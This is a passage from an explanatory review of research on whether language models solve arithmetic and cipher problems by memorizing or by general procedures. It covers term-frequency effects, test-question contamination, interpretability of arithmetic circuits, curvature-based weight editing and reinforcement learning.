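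The instructions for the two kinds of paragraph also differed, which probably favoured the procedural paragraphs. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 for procedural knowledge as a hint to solving the problem, but told it not to explain how the factual knowledge was connected to the question. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, could therefore pass on a suitable approach, and choosing one is often a large part of solving a hard problem.

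Wu and colleagues then had QwQ-32B extract 32 million short procedures from other models' reasoning traces, and let reasoning models consult them. Average accuracy over six tests rose from 50.0% to 58.0%. About 3 of these 8 points came from keeping the shorter of several attempts, which helped even without the procedures. In a smaller comparison, procedures from programming problems helped more than those from mathematics problems, even on the AIME, a mathematics competition. The researchers suggest that habits such as breaking down a problem and checking special cases carry over between the two fields.

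The researchers state that good procedural text is rare in ordinary web data, but they didn't measure how common it is. Their results show what models can use when it is in the prompt, but not what models learned from pretraining. The two may differ, since Cook and colleagues found that models followed instructions in the prompt more reliably than the same instructions in training data. Fine-tuning models on the two sets of paragraphs, then testing them on new problems without any paragraph in the prompt, could show how facts and methods compare in training.

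## Evidence for memorization: word frequency and leaked test questions

Models often seem to rely on memory, even though they can learn a procedure from a description under the right conditions. They tend to do much better on problems whose numbers or wording are common in the training data, and some can reproduce a test question after reading only part of it.

### Common and rare numbers

A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 times 18 as on 24 times 18. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using three models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public dataset. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, then asked the models to add or multiply a number below 100 and a number from 1 to 50, usually after showing them a few solved examples.

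The researchers ranked the numbers by frequency and subtracted the accuracy on the rarest tenth from the accuracy on the most common tenth. The table gives this gap in percentage points for the largest model, GPT-J, when the prompt included two solved examples. For the last two columns, the researchers counted how often two numbers appear within five words of each other.

| Task | Overall accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
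|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

GPT-J got most multiplications right when the first number was among the most common in its pretraining data, the Pile, and most of them wrong when it was among the rarest. Its accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher for 24 than for 23. Even the rarer numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, so the model had seen them in training. Razeghi and colleagues argue that nobody should claim a model can reason without first showing that its accuracy holds across such differences in frequency.

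They make no causal claim, and the size of the numbers is an obvious alternative explanation. The most common tenth of the roughly 100 first numbers is only about ten numbers, probably small or round ones such as 2 and 10, which are easier to multiply than 87. Comparing 23 with 24 mostly avoids this problem, but 24 has many more factors.

The gap also depends on how hard the task is. It can't exceed the accuracy on common numbers, and it must shrink as overall accuracy approaches 100%, so a small gap can mean that a model is very good or very bad at a task. The smaller models had much smaller gaps, although they solved little except problems with common numbers. GPT-J converted decades to years almost perfectly after eight examples, and its gap disappeared.

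### Common and rare versions of a task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, varied the task instead of the numbers. They encoded 100 ordinary sentences with each of the 25 possible shift ciphers and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them without writing out intermediate steps. In a large sample of web text, the most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. With every other shift, it decoded fewer than 3%. A person who can move letters by one place and by three can also move them by two, but GPT-4 decoded only 2% of the sentences with a shift of 2. Its wrong answers were often fluent. With a shift of 8, for example, it decoded "But this time, there may also be another reason" as "Say what you, think and then be silent."

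Another of their tests is closer to the two-step arithmetic in the Command R study. GPT-4 had to either multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, which has no special use. It got 33% of the temperature conversions right and none of the other problems. When the researchers chose inputs that gave both kinds of problem the same answers, it scored 44% on the conversions and 0% on the others.

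GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. It sorted numbers almost equally well into ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), which web text mentions about equally often, so reversing an order is not hard in itself.

These results are hard to reconcile with a single general method for shifting letters or for multiplying and adding, but easier to reconcile with narrow methods, each learned from documents about one version of a task. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 was by far the most common. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers, while people use 13 in online forums to hide puzzle answers. If so, GPT-4 learned more from explanations than from more frequent examples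 of use, as the procedural account would predict. The small shifts may also be easier, though that wouldn't explain why GPT-4 failed with 2.

### Written steps and reasoning models

GPT-4 failed on rare shifts when answering without written steps, whereas the Command R study traced answers that included them. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, repeated the cipher test with seven-letter words and asked models to decode one letter at a time. GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts without written steps, but averaged 32% across all shifts with them.

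The researchers compared the pattern of errors with the patterns that different strategies would produce. If a model moves each letter one place at a time and gets each move right 99% of the time, it should decode a seven-letter word 87% of the time with a shift of 2 (14 moves) and 43% of the time with a shift of 12 (84 moves). Accuracy should be lowest, at about 40%, with a shift of 13, which takes the most moves (91) because the model can go the other way around the alphabet for larger shifts. A model that had only memorized common ciphers would instead do best at 13.

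GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed both patterns. Accuracy generally fell as the shift increased, but it jumped at a shift of 13 and rose again between shifts of 20 and 25. Accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. GPT-4 scored 70% when the answers were common words and 26% when they were improbable strings of letters. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 solved the equivalent task almost perfectly, so it could do the necessary arithmetic. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that written reasoning combines memorization with genuine but error-prone reasoning.

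o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, closed much of the performance gap between common and rare tasks. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that an early version of o1 scored about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time.

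Scores this high could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was clearly better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the encoded sentence was improbable, o1 decoded a shift of 13 more accurately than a shift of 12. It also used far more tokens on rare ciphers and acronyms, even where its accuracy was the same. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

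Slightly later models did better still. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models on words encoded with all 25 shifts. With a brief instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini decoded 93.6% at its lowest effort setting and 98.4% at its highest. The researchers apparently used 25 words for each shift, so 98.4% means ten errors in 625 words. Even if all ten errors fell on one shift, o3-mini would have decoded 15 of the 25 words for that shift. Three years before the study appeared, GPT-4 had failed almost completely on most shifts.

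This test used only the most probable words, so it can't show whether o3-mini also handles improbable answers well. An example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) suggests that such answers remained difficult for at least one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The model decoded a message but failed to encode one with a shift of 3, getting the intermediate steps right but the final answer wrong. An encoded message is very improbable text, so the failure fits the earlier pattern, though it is only one case.

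The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, and they probably solve simple ciphers too easily for any frequency effect to show.

### How a preference for frequent answers develops

All of these comparisons are correlational, because nobody changed how often a number or a cipher appeared in the training data. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied how often country names appeared, for questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times as large as France, but France appears about three times as often in their training data, so a model that picks the name it has seen more often gets this question wrong. The shortcut often works, though, because larger countries tend to get more mentions.

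To find out which strategy a model was using, the researchers fitted a formula to its choices throughout training:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b + w₁ log(n₁/n₂) + w₂ log(v₁/v₂)

Here p is the probability that the model chooses the first country in the question, n₁ and n₂ are how many times each country has appeared in training so far, and v₁ and v₂ are the countries' areas. The constant b represents a preference for whichever country comes first or last. The researchers removed each term in turn and measured how much worse the formula predicted the model's choices.

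Models with 163 million parameters were trained on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with synthetic sentences that stated correct comparisons. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the data, the models went through three phases, choosing first the country whose name was more frequent, then the one in a particular position, and finally the one with the larger area. With 0.01% or none, they never learned to choose by area. With 1%, they skipped the second phase.

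In another experiment, the researchers selected ordinary text that mentioned all countries about equally often. The models' preference for frequent countries became much weaker. When the researchers also balanced the synthetic sentences, the models learned the correct method soonest. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the shortcut, although selecting text this way also changes its subject matter.

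To check whether the models had memorized the comparisons, the researchers withheld a random 20% of country pairs from the synthetic sentences. The model's choices came to depend on area about as strongly for these pairs as for the others, so it had learned something about each country, such as its area or rank, that it could apply to new pairs. Yet frequency can affect a model's answers even after it has learned a rule that works for new cases. In the main experiments, accuracy stayed higher throughout training when the right answer was the country mentioned more often.

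The same phases appeared in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained only on natural text. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare countries by area. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion tokens. At the largest model's first available checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the comparison tasks, which also covered films, people, universities and US states. The researchers did not alter OLMo-2's data, so they can't show that frequency caused the shortcut at this scale.

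Country comparisons also require stored facts, so they isolate procedure less well than arithmetic does. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the three phases may not appear in tasks with a different structure.

### Why a frequency effect fits both accounts

Frequency would affect accuracy if models retrieved answers, because a model is more likely to remember an answer it has seen often. But it could also affect the accuracy of a model that applies a general method. To multiply 87 by 46, the model first has to represent both numbers correctly. If it saw 87 less often than 24 in training, it may make more errors in representing 87, and a correct method of multiplication can't fix them.

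The probability of the answer can matter for a similar reason. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

An encoded message has only one right output, so a perfect estimate of the first factor on the right would determine the answer. A model's estimate is imperfect, so the second factor can also affect its output. For example, suppose a model's estimate of the first factor is three times as high for "emit", the right answer, as for "exit". If "exit" is ten times as common in text, the model will favour "exit" by 10 to 3. A model that decodes letters by a general but unreliable method would therefore make more errors on rare words. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models literally perform this calculation.

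To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to distinguish the frequency of a whole calculation from the frequency of its parts. If a model retrieves 24 × 18 = 432 from memory, its accuracy should depend on how often that calculation appeared in its training data, even among calculations with equally common numbers. If it applies a method but represents some numbers more reliably than others, the frequency of 24 and 18 should matter more than the frequency of the whole calculation.

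GPT-J's gap for multiplication grew from 77.6 to 89.9 points when the researchers counted the first number together with the answer instead of the first number alone. The larger gap doesn't show that GPT-J had memorized the products, because the new ranking may also favour easier calculations. When calculations are ranked by the first number alone, the second can be anything from 1 to 50. Ranking by the first number and the answer can put calculations in which both numbers are small at the top, and those are easier for any method.

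The absence of a frequency effect is also ambiguous, because a model that had memorized every subtraction between 0 and 20 would answer the common and rare ones equally well. The arithmetic questions in the Command R study use such small numbers that a frequency test on them would be unlikely to detect retrieval.

### Matching a model's answers to its training data

A more direct approach is to check whether the probabilities a model assigns to answers follow the statistics of its training data. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues tested this in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) using the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile.

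The researchers first collected pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its correct answer. They used a separate model to judge which phrases were close in meaning. For each pair, they calculated

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = C(both) / C(question phrase)

where C is the number of times the phrases occur in the Pile, and a pair counts when both phrases are in the same document. For instance, if a phrase about Belgium's capital appeared 10,000 times and shared a document with "Brussels" 6,000 times, the result would be 0.6. The researchers then ranked the phrase pairs by this number and by the probability that the language model gave to the answer phrase. They call the correlation between the two rankings distributional memorization.

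The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. It was weaker for MMLU, which mixes knowledge with reasoning, and insignificant for translation. As the models grew, performance improved on every task, but the correlation increased only for TriviaQA. For MMLU, translation and GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the larger models' probabilities moved further from the statistics of the Pile. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models improve at factual questions partly by memorizing more, and at the other tasks mainly by generalizing.

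They also used gradients to estimate the influence of pretraining documents, which was largest for TriviaQA, smaller for MMLU and smallest for translation. This result, from different models and public data, resembles the Command R finding that single documents matter more for factual questions than for reasoning.

For mathematics, however, the evidence is weak. Every Pythia model scored below 5% on GSM8K, so the measure mostly describes how models rate correct solutions that they can't produce. A lower correlation is defined as more generalization, but a model that assigned probabilities at random would also have a low correlation. The method may also miss arithmetic recalled from training data, because the model it uses to match phrases by meaning may not treat "47 - 28" and "19" as related.

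Simple counts, however, showed that sufficiently large models performed better on all four tasks when the Pile contained more phrase pairs from a question. Wang and colleagues note that this could reflect either memorization or better generalization from more relevant data.

### Leaked test questions

Wang and colleagues checked that the Pile contained no long passages from their tests. Newer models train on far more text, and some have clearly memorized well-known tests. Wu, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) by giving models only the beginning of a question. A model that can supply the missing words exactly has almost certainly seen the question before.

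Given the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The difference in reproducing the text is hard to explain without memorization. The difference in correct answers means little, because this version of Llama correctly answered only 1.6% of the questions even when they were complete.

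The table compares older tests with tests published after Qwen2.5. The accuracy figures are averages over 16 attempts per question, so they differ from the single-attempt figures above.

| Test | Rest of question reproduced from first 60% | Accuracy, full question | Accuracy, first 60% | Accuracy, first 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 68.5% | 45.5% | 31.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 18.3% | 14.6% | 14.2% |
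| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 3.4% | 3.1% |

On the 2024 AIME, the model did almost as well with the first 40% of a question as with all of it. It can't have calculated those answers, because most of the question was missing. On the 2025 AIME, its accuracy fell to zero without the full text, as expected for new problems. Its score on complete questions was also much lower than in 2024, though each competition has only 30 problems and the two may differ in difficulty.

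A model that has memorized a question may not have memorized its answer, since it could recall the question's missing words and then solve the problem. The researchers found that Qwen's responses often contained coherent solutions, which suggested to them that the training data included published problems with worked solutions. A model could have learned both an answer and a method from such material.

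The newer Qwen3 models showed similar signs of memorization. The 14-billion-parameter model reproduced 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions exactly before its later training and 7.4% afterward, but the later version still answered 24.8% of the incomplete questions correctly. Later training can therefore make a model less likely to continue a question word for word without removing everything it memorized about that question. A low reproduction rate in a finished chat model is weak evidence that its training data did not include the test questions.

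To create a test that couldn't have leaked, the researchers wrote a program that generates random calculations with 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers from 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They call the set RandomCalculation. One five-step problem has the answer 8586.00036544592, which no model is likely to have stored. The Qwen2.5 models were accurate on short calculations but got worse as the number of steps increased, though in one of the two prompt formats accuracy peaked at three steps.

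The clean test also explained a puzzling result. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. On RandomCalculation, correct rewards reliably improved its scores, but random rewards did not. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had mainly helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers.

Small errors at each step add up, as they do with ciphers, so Qwen's accuracy would decline on longer calculations even if it had a method. The same decline would occur if Qwen retrieved each step from memory and sometimes failed. But it can't have retrieved the solution to a whole random calculation, so it must at least have a method for breaking the calculation into steps and combining the results.

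Leaked questions therefore show that a model's score on a well-known test can greatly overstate its ability to solve new problems, but not how it handles the new problems it does solve. Ruis and colleagues wrote their own arithmetic questions from templates and searched the influential documents for the answers, so their evidence doesn't depend on a published test having stayed out of the training data. They claim that models can, in principle, produce reasoning traces by combining what they learned from documents about similar procedures. They don't deny that contamination happens, or that models' reasoning can be brittle and depend on the statistics of the pretraining data. Their claim is compatible with Qwen's memorized answers and GPT-4's failures on rare ciphers, but it is weaker than their paper's title, in which procedural knowledge "drives" reasoning.

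## What models' internal computations show about arithmetic

Retrieval and an unreliable general method would both make a model worse on rare numbers, so accuracy alone can't show which one a model uses. Researchers can also change single parts of the trained network during a calculation and observe the effect on the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with four models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =" without written steps.

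### Heuristic neurons

The researchers ran the model on this prompt but replaced the output of one component with its output for a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model then became less likely to answer 158, or more likely to answer 38, the component was involved in the calculation. They found that a few attention heads, which are separate units within the attention layers, copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then calculate the answer there. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average outputs, the model kept 96% of its performance.

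About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those feed-forward layers were enough for the calculation. Each responds to a pattern in the numbers, which the researchers call a heuristic. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the model's scores for numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to just one of the numbers in the prompt and pass information about it to later layers.

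Several heuristics together can give an answer that none of them gives alone. The table shows how this could work for 226 - 68. The first neuron is the real one described above, and the other two are hypothetical examples of types that the researchers found. Each neuron adds one point to every answer that fits its pattern.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 160 | Total |
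|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 159 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model has memorized many simple rules and combines them to get the answer. The model isn't using a lookup table of sums. With numbers up to 1,000, about 26,000 different subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so the first neuron can't be storing the answer to a single subtraction. The neurons also don't follow the school method of working through the digits from right to left and borrowing where necessary.

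The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic. Disabling all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums that heuristic applied to, and by less on other sums. When the model got a sum wrong, it still had enough relevant neurons, but they supported the right answer slightly less than when it got a sum right.

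The heuristics also developed gradually. In Pythia, a model with public checkpoints, they already accounted for most of the arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint where the model had good accuracy, and the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. This is mildly reassuring for attribution, because Grosse and colleagues had warned that influence scores could miss sudden reorganizations during training.

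The researchers defined the types of heuristic themselves, and counted a neuron as a given type if 60% of its behaviour matched that type. Llama 3 represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, and a model that reads each digit separately might learn something closer to the method taught in school.

### Addition in Claude

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers broke the model's activity into patterns called features, which they can often interpret, and mapped how the features affect one another.

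Claude uses two parallel paths to add two numbers whose sum is 95. One estimates the size of the result as "near 92". The other works out that the result ends in 5, using a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. This agrees well with the heuristics in Llama 3, which also include ranges and last digits. The last-digit path contains a small lookup table of memorized sums of one-digit numbers.

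When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced this longer exchange and found the same two paths. Their explanation is that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add through a separate process.

A web page about carrying digits might therefore teach a model to describe addition without teaching it to add. If so, a procedural document could rank high for a reasoning trace because it affects the trace's wording. This is less of a concern for the order of steps in a slope calculation, because the model can read each written result before it continues.

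The Anthropic researchers also found the feature for 6 and 9 in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude used it to predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement ended.

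Such texts may have helped to train the feature, because a model predicts them better if it adds correctly. A search of the training data for "36 + 59 = 95" would miss them. The Command R search for answers had the same limitation, because it covered only calculations written out in a document.

### Whether the heuristics form an algorithm

Other researchers describe addition as a more orderly process. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape that circles round as it advances. They propose that the models add by combining rotations, as on a clock face. In a circle with period T, the number a has the angle

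2πa / T

and adding two numbers means adding their angles. With a period of 10, 36 lies at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. The total is one and a half turns, which ends at the same place as the number 5. A circle with period 10 therefore gives the last digit, and one with a longer period gives the approximate size, much like the two paths in Claude.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons that carry out this kind of calculation. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model calculated 6 + 8 = 14 and then converted 14 to February, rather than counting round a circle of 12 months. When the researchers transferred the internal state from the month question to an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14.

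Just 28 neurons in one layer performed most of the addition, and disabling them reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group calculates the sum modulo its period. For example, two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and disabling those two shifts probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

Nikankin and colleagues would probably classify such a neuron as a rule about odd and even numbers. The two accounts may therefore partly describe the same neurons, individually or as a group. But Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one model, so their account may not extend to multiplication. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified explanation of arithmetic an open problem.

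The same neurons seem to support arithmetic across formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They found a small set of neurons in the later layers that was important in all three formats. When a model got an addition or subtraction right in one format and wrong in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

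The researchers conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures come from how it is activated. The claim of a shared circuit is well supported, although only 31% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats. The repairs are harder to interpret. They copied the activity of neurons that produce the answer, so they may have supplied the correct result without showing what had gone wrong earlier in the network.

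A shared circuit makes it more plausible that sums in a program could help a model with the same sums in an English reasoning trace. The formats can still differ in difficulty. Llama 3 8B answered 97% of the multiplications correctly in code but only 65% in word problems.

### Separating weights by curvature

Heuristic neurons show how a model calculates, but not whether arithmetic has more in common with recall or with other reasoning. To study this, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed the parts of a model's weights that have little effect on its average loss, then tested which abilities the model lost. They identified those parts with K-FAC, the curvature estimate that EK-FAC refines.

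The idea is that a model uses the same weights for general abilities across many texts, but recites a memorized passage using weights that matter for few other texts. Suppose the researchers measure curvature on 1,000 texts. A direction in the weights with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1. A direction that matters only for reciting one passage might have a curvature of 50 for that passage and 0 for the rest, for an average of 0.05. A direction can therefore have a strong effect on one memorized passage and still look almost flat on average.

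For each matrix of weights W, K-FAC gives a set of input directions v and output directions u. The researchers rewrote the matrix as a sum of components,

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

and ranked the components by curvature. They kept the highest-ranked ones until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the others to zero. They made this change in the feed-forward layers 23 to 25 of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, which has 32 layers.

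Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word, and afterwards it could continue 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The table shows how much of its original performance the edited model kept on different kinds of tasks.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
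| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

Accuracy fell more on arithmetic than on factual recall. Within factual recall, it fell most on rare facts. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% in relative terms, while accuracy at naming countries' largest cities hardly changed.

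In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly calculated 80 and 160, but then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260. The researchers chose this example, and they say that other answers changed more.

The results for logic may look better than they are because some of the tests have only two possible answers, so a model can keep much of its score by guessing. In the paper's example of improved logic, the edited model correctly concludes that "False or not (True) and False" is false, but it reaches that answer by grouping the expression wrongly and evaluating one part of it as true. The results on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro are more convincing, since accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer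 science.

### What low curvature means

The damage to arithmetic doesn't prove that the model had memorized sums. In the example with 1,000 texts, an addition circuit might have a curvature of 5 for ten pages of arithmetic and 0 for the rest. Its average would also be 0.05, the same as for the memorized passage, even if it could add any two numbers. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the components they removed may contain precise structure for calculation rather than memorized answers.

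The choice of layers may have contributed too. The researchers edited the layers where the edit best suppressed recitation. In Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, the heuristic neurons for arithmetic are in the second half of the network. If OLMo-2 is similar, the edit changed the layers that do the calculating.

Later work confirms the basic idea but shows how much it depends on the data. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) calculated curvature exactly, layer by layer, in a small image classifier that had been forced to memorize 500 images of random noise with random labels. Keeping only the 45 directions with the highest curvature in the first layer left accuracy on real images almost unchanged but reduced accuracy on the noise images to below 30%. In the last layer, the same procedure couldn't separate the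 real images from the noise images.

In another experiment, they gave 10% of the real images wrong labels. In one of the later layers, memorized labels separated clearly from general ability only when the researchers measured curvature on correctly labelled images. For language models, Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on a general mixture of training text, of which arithmetic is probably a small part. It would be useful to measure it on pages of arithmetic instead. If the components needed for addition then ranked near the top by curvature, many different sums would have to share them, which would be evidence against the model having memorized the answers.

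### A general procedure with memorized steps

The results for OLMo-2 seem to conflict with the Command R study. If arithmetic depends on the same sort of weights as factual recall, documents containing the right sums should be influential, but in the Command R study they rarely were.

The two findings are compatible if a model uses memorized steps within a general procedure. For example, a model solving (7 - 4) * 7 could follow a general rule about brackets but recall the results 3 and 21. The sheep problem shows that a model can do one of these without the other.

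Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) give further evidence for this division in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, which separates setting up a calculation from carrying it out. When Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models answered word problems without written steps, the calculation caused most of the errors. Written steps helped mainly with the calculation and did little for the set-up. The researchers also transferred internal states between problems and found that the models represent a problem's structure before they calculate the result.

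Claude shows a similar split when it completes (4 + 5) * 3. The features for 4 + 5 normally lead it to answer 9, but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, it uses 9 as an intermediate result and answers 27. The model can therefore use the same stored sum in many different procedures.

The Command R scores could easily fail to reflect the memorized steps. Ruis and colleagues calculated influence on the whole completion, and a digit that the model already predicts with near certainty adds almost nothing to the score. The high correlations between similar questions may therefore be weak evidence about where the sums came from.

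The Command R scores leave out the attention layers, but that omission is a less likely explanation. In Llama 3, attention brings the numbers together, but the feed-forward layers calculate the result, and the Command R scores include the feed-forward layers.

Heuristic neurons offer another explanation, which doesn't require the model to remember whole sums. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 could develop from thousands of different subtractions. Each document would then have a small influence on many questions, and a document containing the exact answer would have no special importance. Ruis and colleagues attribute this pattern to procedural knowledge, but it could arise here without any document explaining a procedure. The Command R scores alone can't show whether the model learned a method from explanations or a collection of rules from examples.

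Researchers could look for the memorized steps by combining the two approaches. If eₖ is a direction in the weights and hₖ is its curvature, the influence of a document is a sum over directions:

I(x) = −Σₖ (∇f · eₖ)(∇L · eₖ) / hₖ

Researchers could add up the contributions to a document's score from high-curvature and low-curvature directions separately. If a model uses a general procedure that draws on memorized arithmetic results, a program for calculating slopes should get most of its score from the high-curvature directions, and a page stating that 47 - 28 = 19 should get most of its score from the low-curvature ones.

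Memorization and generalization can therefore both contribute to a single answer. They can also compete, as in the country comparisons by Chan and colleagues, where a bias towards familiar names persisted after the model had learned the correct rule. When calculating a slope, a model may follow a method that works for any two points, recall one subtraction it has seen many times, and work out the next by combining rules about ranges and last digits.

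## Whether the findings extend to models trained by reinforcement learning

The Command R models wrote short traces and had no reinforcement learning on reasoning. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 do have this training, and they can write traces of thousands of tokens in which they often check their work and start over. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to use procedures it already has, the 2024 findings probably apply to these models too. If it creates new procedures, pretraining documents explain less of what these models do.

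### What a model can learn from its own attempts

In the setup studied by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a program checks each final answer and gives a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A common training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and gives each attempt the score

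A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Attempts with positive scores become more probable and those with negative scores less so. If two of eight attempts are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the right attempts score 1.7 and the wrong ones -0.6. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (A small constant added to σ prevents division by zero.)

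During reinforcement learning, the model sees only solutions it wrote itself, so it has to solve a problem before training can reinforce anything. Its chance of doing so depends on what it learned in pretraining. But training on easy problems can also make individual steps more reliable, until the model can combine enough of them to solve a hard problem.

### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

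DeepSeek reported that reflection, in which a model re-examines its own reasoning, emerges during reinforcement learning. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found signs of it earlier, during pretraining. The researchers put small errors into worked solutions so that they led to wrong answers, added the word "Wait," and let a model continue. They tested 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on six sets of problems in mathematics, programming, logic and general knowledge.

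In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, the model recovered from at least one error. One 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, trained on only 198 billion tokens, wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" Accuracy rose with pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76 on a logarithmic scale.

Models had more difficulty correcting their own mistakes. For this test, the researchers kept only the questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly. Models corrected at least one mistake in 154 of the 240 combinations, or 64%. This is a low bar, because some problem sets had hundreds of questions and a second try sometimes succeeds by luck. A more informative measure is the share of responses that explicitly acknowledged an error, which rose with pretraining on all six sets. Its correlations with pretraining ranged from 0.49 to 0.88, compared with 0.09 to 0.69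 for accuracy. The models seem to have learned to point out errors before they could reliably fix them.

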